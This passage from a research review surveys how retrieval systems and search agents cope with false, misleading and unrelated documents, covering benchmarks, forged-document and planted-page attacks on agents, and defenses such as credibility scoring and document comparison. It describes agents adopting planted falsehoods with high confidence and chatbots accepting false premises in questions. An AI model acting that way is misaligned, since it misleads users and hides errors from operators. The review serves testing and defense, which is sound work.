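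The misleading posts are closest to false documents because they point to a wrong verdict, but many contain no false statement. In one, a frustrated user asks, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", and a model treats this as evidence of a tax increase. Another mentions a cost of $300 million, which a model uses to support a claim about $300 billion. Other models' labels mostly matched GPT-4's. On the supporting and misleading documents, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

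Eight models judged whether each claim was true or false. The table gives the percentage they got right. "Linked documents" are the posts collected for that claim, whatever their label.

| Model | No documents | Top search result | Top five results | Linked documents | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
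| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |

Every model did best with no documents. An ordinary search of the collection lowered most models' scores by only a few points, though DeepSeek-R1's fell by 12 with five results. Four of the eight models scored higher with five results than with one, although Zeng and colleagues write that retrieving more documents often hurts performance. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia searches usually helped. The results may differ because of what the searches could find, since only 36% of the RAGuard claims have a supporting post.

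With only misleading posts, all eight models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the prompt included a warning that the context was not always relevant or correct. This drop is partly due to how the researchers chose the posts. GPT-4 had already classified each one as favoring the wrong verdict, so a model that followed them all would score close to zero. The scores of 27% to 46% suggest that the models often went against the posts. The paper reports an average relative loss of 46.5%, which matches the table only if OLMo-1B is left out. With all eight models, the average is 43.5%.

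Only Llama 3 has a separate score for the unrelated posts. It got 62.5% right with no documents, 50.2% with unrelated posts and 36.8% with misleading ones, so its score fell by about 12 points with unrelated posts and about 26 with misleading ones. This agrees with the laboratory results, but the unrelated and misleading scores come from different sets of claims, because only 788 claims have a misleading post. Those claims may have been harder anyway, and the paper gives no baseline for them alone.

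The scores for linked documents are harder to interpret because the paper describes the test inconsistently, in one place as supplying a single document and in another as supplying all of a claim's documents. Llama 3's 61.1% can't be a plain average over single documents, since its scores on unrelated and misleading posts would limit that average to about 57% even with a perfect score on supporting posts. The models may have received several posts together, in which case the scores reflect how they handled a mixture.

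In one example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly rejected a false claim when the prompt included either one or five posts collected for other claims, but got it wrong when the prompt included a single misleading post. In another, GPT-4o misjudged a true claim from memory but got it right when given a supporting post. When a misleading post was mixed in with supporting ones, it returned to the wrong verdict. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't measure how often such results occur.

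They also gave 64 claims to four people, two at PhD level in neighboring fields and two with only a basic knowledge of politics. Each person judged the claims from memory and then again with one post per claim. The posts helped the two non-experts and made little difference to the experts, while the models did worse with them.

This is weaker evidence that people resist misleading posts than it seems. The sample had 36 supporting posts, 20 misleading and eight unrelated. Someone who believed every supporting and misleading post and guessed on the rest would get about 40 of the 64 claims right, or 62.5%. The non-experts could therefore have improved without recognizing any of the misleading posts. It is more striking that the models did worse with posts that were mostly helpful.

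Even with CRAG, the document-checking method from the Magic Mushroom tests, the older model Llama 2 scored lower with the linked documents (37.2%) than without any documents (50.6%). Zeng and colleagues did not test Llama 2 on the same documents without CRAG, so CRAG may have reduced the harm or added to it.

### Health advice from real and invented pages

RAGuard's labels depend on how GPT-4 interpreted each post. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* avoids this problem by using web pages that human assessors had judged for correctness and credibility. Its questions are about whether a treatment works, with 27 on general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and 22 on COVID-19. "Helpful" pages agree with the medical consensus, and "harmful" ones contradict it.

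The researchers also used six kinds of adversarial document written by a language model. Some were reworded harmful pages, and others were helpful pages with the facts inverted. The "Liar" documents were written from only the question and the wrong answer. The table shows how often two of the six models agreed with the medical consensus when given one document and a neutrally worded question.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
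|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Helpful page, facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Liar document | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

Real misinformation lowered GPT-5's score on general health by 38 points and GPT-4.1's by 51. The Liar documents lowered scores far more, so experiments that use only purpose-written falsehoods may exaggerate the harm from ordinary misleading pages. The rewritten pages lowered scores less than the real ones did, so machine-written text is not always more persuasive. These comparisons are approximate because the number of pages per question varied between the kinds of document.

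On COVID-19, harmful pages lowered GPT-5's score by only 6 points. The researchers suggest that developers trained the models more heavily against pandemic misinformation than against, for example, the claim that toothpaste cures pimples. That would fit the Bayesian account, in which firm knowledge makes a reader harder to mislead, but they did not test this explanation.

GPT-5 scored slightly higher on COVID-19 questions with rewritten harmful pages (90.7%) than with no document (86.3%). This is weak evidence that misinformation helped the model, because the no-document baseline covers only 22 questions, and one more right answer would have raised it by about 4.5 points and removed the difference. The error margins for the document tests also look too narrow. They appear to be calculated as if every page were an independent test, even though the 175 harmful pages on general health cover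 only 27 questions.

The experiment had no condition with unrelated documents, so it doesn't show how misinformation compares with irrelevant text. The collections it drew on include pages that assessors rated as neutral, which would have made a useful comparison.

It did test how the wording of a question changes the result, using some questions that assumed the right answer and others that assumed the wrong one. For a treatment that does not work, the user in the second kind of question said their doctor had recommended it and asked how it works. Without documents, this wording lowered GPT-4.1's score on general health from 88.9% to 66.7%. With a helpful page, the score was 93.0%, only 5 points below the score for the neutral question. With a harmful page, it was 32.6%, so the page and the wording together lowered the score more than either did alone.

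The researchers report that models always did best when the question assumed the right answer and worst when it assumed the wrong one, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, with helpful pages on COVID-19, GPT-5 scored 86.0% on questions that assumed the right answer and 95.8% on questions that assumed the wrong one.

In another set of tests, which gave GPT-4.1 a mix of good and bad documents, a helpful page offset some of the damage from a Liar document. On general health questions that assumed the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% with the Liar document alone, 39.1% with a helpful page before it and 45.0% with a helpful page after it. GPT-4.1 often got a perfect score with eight helpful passages and two bad ones, but scored 4.35% with two helpful passages and eight Liar passages.

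When a reranker chose the ten passages, more than nine in ten were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 scored 13.0% on neutral questions about general health. This is partly because the researchers had built a collection in which about 77% of the documents were adversarial. Few real collections would be that contaminated, but the reranker did not reduce the share.

### Agents that can check another source

An agent that runs its own searches has an advantage over the models in these tests because it can look elsewhere when it finds a doubtful claim. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether agents do this, using an invented web so that the agents could not rely on memory. GPT-5 generated 15,476 articles about nonexistent laws, companies and events on 77 websites. Shah and Ozgur then removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587 questions.

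Each agent could run searches and read articles for up to 100 rounds. The researchers prompted it to be skeptical and to compare sources. In the adversarial condition, they placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results and left all the truthful articles in place.

| Agent's model | Right answers, ordinary search | Right answers, one false top result | Share of right answers lost |
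|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

The agents barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5's average rose from 6.45 to 6.61 searches and page reads per question. The agents also stayed highly confident in their answers, so a user could not have told from the stated confidence that something had gone wrong.

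One question asks for the maximum fine under an invented law on autonomous agents. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that does not exist and calls the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the top result and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure.

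Those runs of GPT-5 are hard to justify under Bayes' rule. If each article is independent and makes its own figure ten times more likely, four articles against one give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of $2.5 million. Real articles often copy each other, which would lower these odds, and the false article contained a reason to discount the others. But an agent that could not verify that reason should at least have lowered its confidence.

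People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the invented worlds, they got 98% right with ordinary search and 93% with the false article. Each question appeared in both conditions, so some people may have remembered an answer they had already worked out. The result still shows that people could answer the questions with the available articles.

The inserted article was always false and always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of its position. Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. Testing this would require placing the same article lower in the results. The experiment also didn't include a condition with an unrelated article at the top, which would test this report's question more directly. In that case, an agent might lose only the time it took to open the page.

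### Adopting a false claim or giving up

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, counted adopted falsehoods and refusals separately in tests of five newer models working as search agents. They used 300 questions that each require several facts. A language model read each agent's full reasoning and labeled what the forged documents had done to it:

- Adoption means that the agent treated a forged document as valid evidence.
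- Paralysis means that the agent found a contradiction between forged and genuine documents, could not resolve it and declined to answer.
- The labels "refuted" and "neutral" cover agents that the forged text did not compromise. The paper gives no separate rates for these two.

It does report how often an agent gave the right answer with no sign of interference in its reasoning, the closest figure to "no effect". The table shows results from before the agents received any instructions about the attacks, averaged over all five models and three sets of questions. The last three rows cover forged documents of increasing sophistication.

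| Forged documents | Right answer, no interference | Adoption | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – | – |
| Genuine text with the answer swapped | 64% | 9% | 12% |
| Text tailored to the question | 41% | 51% | 5% |
| Text adapted to the agent's weaknesses | 20% | 27% | 48% |

Simple swaps did only moderate damage. These agents adopted the swapped answer on 9% of questions, far less often than DeepSeek-R1 repeated false answers when it had only a single passage. Access to other sources may have helped the agents, but the two experiments also used different models and questions and defined adoption differently.

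The agents gave half as many right answers with the adapted text as with the tailored text, but nearly half of their replies to the adapted text were refusals. If a right answer scores +1, an adoption −1 and a refusal 0, the net score per 100 questions is about −10 for the tailored text and about −7 for the adapted text. These scores leave out the few replies in other categories. They also assume that agents answered wrongly whenever they adopted a document, although the adoption label depends on the agent's reasoning.

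The models also failed in different ways. With adapted text, Qwen-Turbo adopted forged evidence on about half of the questions and gave up on about a fifth. DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted it on about a fifth and gave up on 70%.

These refusals weaken the support for the hypothesis from Wu, Xie and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which unrelated passages made two models refuse more often than misleading ones did. In the newer tests, false text also caused refusals when it contradicted genuine sources, so a model won't necessarily keep answering just because the false text is on topic. Wang and colleagues did not test unrelated documents for comparison. They also wrote the most harmful text specifically to defeat these agents, so the rates do not estimate what an ordinary web search would produce.

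### Commercial chatbots and the news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six public chatbots with web search turned on for 14 days in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages from same-day BBC News reports, asking for details such as a figure, a name or a place.

Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The format inflated these scores somewhat, since they were 16% to 17% lower on average when the chatbots had to write their own answers. Turning off web search lowered accuracy by 31% to 46%. Unlike in RAGuard, search clearly helped in this setting, where the BBC is prominent and well indexed and a correct article existed for every question.

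More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbots retrieved the wrong source or found nothing relevant. When they had the right article, they usually gave the right answer. The wrong source might be a related distractor, such as an accurate report of a similar event. The problem was worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details.

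This suggests that, in everyday use, accurate text about the wrong thing may cause errors more often than misinformation does. The experiment can't show this conclusively, because its questions came from a trusted news organization and the researchers planted no false articles.

Some questions contained a planted falsehood. For example, a question might ask who cut the ribbon when the Kestrel Bridge opened in 1947, although the bridge opened in 1932. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

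Those figures measure how chatbots handle false claims in users' questions, which is a different test from handling false documents. The search may well return accurate articles that contradict the question, and to answer correctly, the chatbot has to notice the conflict and correct the user. With a false document, the user has asserted nothing, and the chatbot has to decide whether to believe its source. The loaded health questions are a closer comparison for these figures, and there a helpful page removed most of the harm for GPT-4.1. The chatbots' much lower scores suggest either that they often failed to find such a page or that they went along with the user anyway.

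As in the laboratory, noticing a falsehood did not guarantee a good answer. The chatbot that caught the most false details, 80%, came second in accuracy on these questions. The most accurate chatbot caught only 59%, and Suzgun and colleagues attribute its accuracy to better retrieval.

Product tests are also limited for comparing kinds of document because citations don't show everything the search step put in the prompt. Suzgun and colleagues could record which pages a chatbot cited, but a chatbot might retrieve a false page and not use it, or use a page without citing it. If it then gives a wrong answer, an outside tester often can't tell whether it relied on a false page, misread an accurate one, or found nothing useful and guessed. Testers would need either the full list of retrieved text for each answer, which the companies hold, or a copy of the system in which they could replace one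 document and run the question again.

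## What the difference means for building and testing retrieval systems

The total harm from unrelated and false documents in a working system depends partly on how often the search returns each kind. In the invented example below, a system answers 1,000 questions. Its search step returns an unrelated document for 300 of them and a false document for 10.

| Document returned | Questions | Added wrong answers | Added abstentions |
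|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 300 | 6 (2%) | 60 (20%) |
| False | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 |

A false document is 25 times as likely as an unrelated one to cause a wrong answer here, but the unrelated documents cause more wrong answers in total, along with 60 abstentions. If the search returned false documents for 12 questions instead of 10, both kinds would cause the same number of wrong answers.

Which kind of document does more harm also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which is again k. If the model would have answered all of these questions correctly without the bad documents, each new abstention loses 1 point and each new wrong answer loses 1 + k. The unrelated documents then lower the score by 66 + 6k points and the false ones by 5 + 5k, so the unrelated documents do more harm at any penalty. With 20 false documents, the false ones do more harm only if k is above 14, and with 100,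 only if k is above about 0.36.

These totals don't show how each failure looks to the user. Someone who gets "I don't know" can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and the operator can count such replies in the logs. A wrong answer taken from a false document looks like any other answer, and if the system cites its sources, the cited document will support it. The model's stated confidence may not reveal the error either, since Shah and Ozgur's search agents stayed highly confident after reading a false top result.

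Average error rates are also a poor measure of the harm from deliberate attacks. Suppose a company's staff ask its system where to send supplier payments, and an attacker plants a page with a different account number. If this is one of 1,000 questions, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points even if the system always got it wrong. But if 200 employees ask that question and half get the false answer, 100 of them will have the attacker's account number, which unrelated text could not have given them.

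### Why relevance filters miss false documents

Operators often filter out passages that score low for relevance. This should remove most unrelated text, but a false document can be as relevant as a correct one. An attacker can also copy the wording of the expected question. A planted page that begins "In what year did the Kestrel Bridge open?" may score higher than a county history that mentions the right year in passing. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (2025) gives the example that a search on whether lemon cures cancer may rank misinformation containing "lemon" and "cancer" above clinical evidence.

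In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested how well search models distinguish true statements from false ones. They compared 12 retrievers and rerankers with the general language models these were built from. Each test item had an opening text and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small factual change, such as "Wireless Bill" instead of "Telegraph Bill". The general models picked the continuation they gave the highest probability, and the retrievers picked the one most similar to the opening. The general models typically scored 60% to 70%, while the retrievers often scored only 25% to 35%. Guessing would score 25%. Some rerankers did better than the retrievers but still scored well below the general models.

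Wu and colleagues then gave the best retriever 996 more continuations to choose from, taken at random from other items, and its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. The retriever had already chosen one of three slightly altered statements over the true one in two-thirds of the items, but adding 996 mostly unrelated statements made it miss only a fifth of the items it had got right. Similarity search is good at rejecting unrelated text but, in this test, was barely better than chance at rejecting false text. The test may understate retrievers' ability, because they are trained to match questions with passages, not to continue a text.

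A language model can also rate each passage before the system writes an answer. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this with five open models. On average, a single relevance rating per passage raised accuracy on all three sets of questions. The benefit was largest when few passages fit in the prompt. When only three fit, the ratings raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 11.4 points on questions with conflicting web results.

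The benefit was much smaller on RAMDocs, a benchmark that mixes correct passages with false and unrelated ones. With room for five passages, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4. More than half of the questions had five passages or fewer, so there was nothing to filter out. The rating scale is probably also a limitation, because it gives its top score to a passage that directly answers the question, as the false Kestrel Bridge document does. Lee and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method that checked passages against each other and favored recent information and majority views. It took about twice as many model calls and was not reliably more accurate.

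### Training models to use the right passage

Training can teach a model to find useful text among distractions. Lee and colleagues, who created NoisyBench, developed a reinforcement learning method called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). A model writes several replies to a training question, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Scoring only the final answer rewards a model that follows a distractor and reaches the right answer by luck, so RARE adds a reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked section of the reasoning.

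The next table gives the harmonic mean of each model's scores on the eleven NoisyBench datasets, before and after training with both rewards.

| Model | Random documents, before | Random documents, after | Hard negatives, before | Hard negatives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 | 44.6 | 24.6 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 | 24.4 | 6.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.5 | 47.6 | 41.6 | 44.4 |

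The paper gives Qwen3-4B's average after training as 55.5 with random documents, but the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6. The improvement is therefore about 25%, not the 55% the paper reports. Much of it comes from one dataset, the logic puzzles in BBEH-Mini. Training with the final-answer reward alone gave an average of 38.1, and adding RARE would have raised that only to 39.4 if the BBEH-Mini score had not changed.

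The results on the retrieval datasets are less impressive than the averages. With random documents, Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on two of the three datasets and slightly better on the third. With hard negatives, it gained 3 to 4 points on each. With hard negatives, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved far more on two of the three, but it did even better on all three when the reward depended only on the final answer.

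RARE helps models cope with distracting text, although its benefit for retrieval is uncertain. Most of the hard negatives contain no false claims, so the results provide little evidence about misinformation. Training on false documents might teach a model to be more careful with them, but calculating the training reward requires knowing which text is helpful, and a live system doesn't have that information.

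Some simpler remedies failed in the same tests. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers lowered its average score with random documents from 35.7 to 21.2. Models given tools such as a retriever and a calculator scored higher than the same models without tools on clean inputs, but lower when the input contained random documents, chat histories or hard negatives.

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models three skills: deciding whether to search, classifying each retrieved document, and answering from what is useful. For the first skill, a model earned 1 point for searching when it could not answer from memory and lost 1 for failing to search. When it could, it earned half a point for not searching and lost half a point for searching. The model usually practiced the skill on which its score had been changing most.

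Wang and colleagues gave the models five documents per question and raised the share of noisy ones from 0% to 100%. A model trained with ARMOR still scored 69% when four of the five documents were noise. When all five were noise, it did about as well as a model answering without documents, and often better. Other methods lost accuracy much faster as the share of noise rose.

These gains may not carry over fully to new kinds of questions. On the two datasets used for training, ARMOR beat the best competing method by 8 to 23 points. On HotpotQA, which was not used for training, it won by only 2 points with Qwen-3-1.7B and 7 with Llama-3.2-3B.

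ARMOR is also unlikely to defend against misinformation. It classifies documents as "golden", "inconsequential" or "irrelevant", with no category for false ones. A document that dates the Kestrel Bridge to 1947 is clearly about the question and answers it, so the model might label it "golden".

*DACL-RAG* (2025) describes another training method and tests it against irrelevant and false documents. The trained model kept its lead over the alternatives with both kinds. Unusually, the two kinds were about equally harmful.

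A method that reduces the harm from irrelevant text can increase the harm from misinformation. *FIDES* (2026) adjusts how much a model relies on retrieved documents versus its memory as it writes. When half of the documents were random, Llama 3 8B lost 12.8 points with ordinary retrieval and 5.7 with FIDES. The paper explains that irrelevant text conflicts only weakly with the model's memory, so the method lets the model fall back on memory. If FIDES suppresses memory when the conflict is strong, as this explanation implies, it would help when the model's knowledge is out of date but do harm when the document is false.

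### Letting documents compete

If a collection contains both true and false accounts, a system can compare them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced the RAMDocs dataset and MADAM-RAG, a method for making this comparison. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its choice. The document copies then see the combined answer and explanation, and can revise their own answers. This repeats for up to three rounds, so five documents can take 18 model calls instead of one.

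RAMDocs has 500 ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born, which has different right answers for the basketball player and the professor. Each question comes with an average of 3.84 documents that support a right answer and 1.70 that are false or irrelevant. A correct reply must include every right answer and no false one. The table shows the percentage of correct replies on RAMDocs and on FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and the documents conflict.

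| Model | Method | FaithEval | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No documents | 26.7 | 5.8 |
| | All documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 32.6 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No documents | 26.4 | 4.2 |
| | All documents in one prompt | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No documents | 31.0 | 2.5 |
| | All documents in one prompt | 21.0 | 25.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 28.0 |

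MADAM-RAG gained 16 to 19 points on FaithEval, which is good evidence that it helps against false documents. It gained only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, which mixes false documents, irrelevant ones and ambiguity, so that result doesn't show which of these problems it helped with.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens as false documents accumulate. They took 200 questions with two right answers, gave each answer one supporting document, and added one to three documents supporting the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46% when the model got all the documents in one prompt. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy but remained more accurate than the single prompt. This is a hard test for any method that relies on comparing documents, because three false documents that agree can look like independent confirmation. The researchers did not run the same test with irrelevant documents.

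Success on artificial documents may not carry over to more natural ones either. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the method to conflicts between Chinese and English sources. The adapted version beat simpler methods on the original benchmark, but a set of fixed rules got every question right by exploiting the documents' repetitive wording. After the researchers made the wording more natural, the adapted version did worse than asking a model once.

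### Scoring credibility

A more direct defense against misinformation is to estimate which documents are false. In an early attempt, *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained a small classifier to detect passages in which a script had swapped the answer. When a quarter of the passages were altered, the classifier found 65% of the altered ones, and 96% of the passages it flagged had been altered. GPT-3.5, given the same task, found 51%, but only 32% of the passages it flagged had been altered, little better than the 25% expected from flagging at random.

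Giving the classifier's verdicts to GPT-3.5 raised its average accuracy from 40.1% to 43.9%. With 35% of the passages altered, its accuracy rose from 24.2% to 28.6%, still below the 36.8% it would have scored with no passages. The classifier was trained on the same kind of script-made alterations, so it might have missed falsehoods written by people.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, used credibility scores to change how a model reads. As described earlier, an attention unit gives each token i a weight a(i). CrAM multiplies this by a credibility value c(i) between 0 and 1 and rescales the results so that they still add up to 1:

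new a(i) = a(i) × c(i) / Σ a(j) × c(j).

It changes only the units that contribute most to false answers, which Deng and colleagues identified by adjusting one unit at a time on 100 questions. Changing all units instead lowered Llama3-8B's score from 36.9% to 22.4%.

The main tests combined four passages from Wikipedia with one false document written by GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers to Natural Questions queries. "Perfect scores" means the researchers told CrAM which document was false. In the last two columns, GPT-3.5 estimated each document's credibility.

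| Model | No documents | Four passages | One false document added | CrAM, perfect scores | CrAM, estimated scores | Low-scoring documents removed, estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.2 | 27.6 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 20.3 | 28.9 | 11.9 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.6 | 33.1 | 16.0 | 36.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |

One false document more than halved each model's score. With perfect credibility scores, CrAM did 1.5 to 4.7 points better than the same model with no false document. This is some of the best evidence that misinformation can help a model that has been warned about it. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because some of the false documents deny the right answer by name, as in "not Röntgen, but Einstein". A model that gives the document less weight might still pick up the name. Most misinformation is less helpful, and on a second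 dataset, TriviaQA, two of the three models did not fully recover. With estimated credibility scores, none fully recovered on either dataset.

CrAM scales credibility scores so that c is 0 for the lowest-scoring document and 1 for the highest, whatever the actual scores. If three sound documents scored 8, 9 and 10, the one scoring 8 would get no weight in the adjusted units. Credibility scores also don't solve the problem of unrelated text, because a true passage about sourdough deserves a high score even when the question is about something else.

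Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, tried to address both problems by scoring individual facts. Their system breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, so it can discard a false date and keep a true fact from the same page. It gives each statement a reliability score of

α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility,

where α sets the balance. It then links the best statements into a chain of reasoning. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

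| Statement | Relevance | Credibility | Score at α = 0.4 | Score at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Kestrel Bridge opened in 1932 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The Kestrel Bridge opened in 1947 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| The bridge's towers stand on granite piers | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Wild yeast makes sourdough rise | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

At α = 0.7, the false date ranks second. At α = 0.4, it ranks last, but the sourdough fact moves ahead of it. With a single weighted score, more protection against one kind of bad text therefore means less against the other. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 0.4 gave the best balance. Higher values made the system easier to mislead, and lower ones could exclude useful information.

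ReliableRAG's results again depend on where the credibility scores come from. On HotpotQA, adding one false document lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 19.3%. With perfect scores, the two versions of ReliableRAG reached 53.4% and 55.1%. With scores from a language model, they reached 40.3% and 32.3%. The much simpler method of removing low-scoring documents reached 38.6% with the same scores, less than 2 points below the better version.

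This gap points to a basic problem with asking a model to score credibility. If the model can give the bridge's opening date without retrieval, the system may not need to look it up, and otherwise the model has little basis for scoring 1932 above 1947. Independent evidence, such as a publisher's record of corrections or the original document, could make the score more reliable.

### A test plan for one system

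Published results come from other models, collections and prompts, so operators should test their own system. The plan below runs every question under eight conditions.

| Documents in the prompt | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| None | What the model can answer from memory |
| Correct | Whether it uses good evidence |
| False | How often it adopts the false answer |
| Related distractor | How often it mistakes related text for an answer |
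| Unrelated | How much irrelevant text disrupts it |
| Correct and false | Whether it can resolve a contradiction |
| Correct and related distractor | Whether it can find the right passage among similar ones |
| Correct and unrelated | Whether clutter makes it miss the answer |

*RbFT* (2025) gives a practical way to make the bad documents. It draws unrelated documents at random from the collection and related ones from low in the search results, for example below rank 50. For false documents, a language model invents a wrong answer and rewrites the retrieved text to support it. An operator should also take some related distractors from the top of the results, since users will encounter those, and add some false documents written by people. Someone should check that the related and unrelated documents don't contain the answer.

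The bad documents should have the same length and position in the prompt, so that any difference in results comes from their content. In the mixed runs, the correct document should come first for half of the questions and last for the other half. The prompt and the reply length limit should match the live system, because Mazuryk and colleagues found that these settings could make random text appear helpful.

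The run without documents shows which questions the model can answer from memory and which it can't. An operator needs results for both groups, but the protocol in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* keeps only the questions the model can answer from memory.

The same run also shows whether a defense makes retrieval worthwhile. In tests of long answers, *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's factual accuracy score was 75.88% with no retrieval and 39.87% when all the retrieved evidence was polluted. A defense that filters contradictory text and can fall back on the model's memory raised the score on polluted evidence to 78.00%, only about 2 points higher than with no retrieval. Any defense should also be tested in the run with only correct documents, in case it discards good evidence.

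The tester should count right answers, false answers adopted from the documents, other wrong answers and abstentions separately for each condition. Telling the model to correct errors is an easy remedy to try, but it should be tested the same way, since such instructions made some of the models in Feng and colleagues' experiment perform worse.

The number of questions depends on the size of the effect. If b questions go from right to wrong when the document changes, c go from wrong to right, and n is the total, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary between samples, is

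√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In a hypothetical test of 400 questions, a false document spoils 120 right answers and corrects 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the effect is clear. If an unrelated document spoils 28 answers and corrects 20, accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the drop could easily be chance. Reducing that standard error to 1 point would take about 1,200 questions at the same rates.

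To estimate the total harm, the operator also needs to know how often each kind of document occurs. Reviewers can label a random sample of passages from the system's logs and multiply each kind's frequency by the harm it did in the test. The estimate will be imprecise for rare kinds. If 1% of passages are false, a sample of 500 would contain about five, but anywhere from one to nine would be unsurprising. The estimate also can't predict a targeted attack, so questions about payments, medical doses or account access need separate tests, with false documents written for those questions.

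Finally, the tester can check whether the model is less confident in false answers it takes from documents than in correct answers. The tester can use either the model's stated confidence or the probability it assigns to its answer. Suppose the system withholds every answer below 80% confidence. If the model adopts 100 false answers and is at least 80% confident in 90 of them, the rule blocks only 10. The same rule might block most of the errors caused by unrelated text, so the tester should report the rule's results separately for each kind of document.
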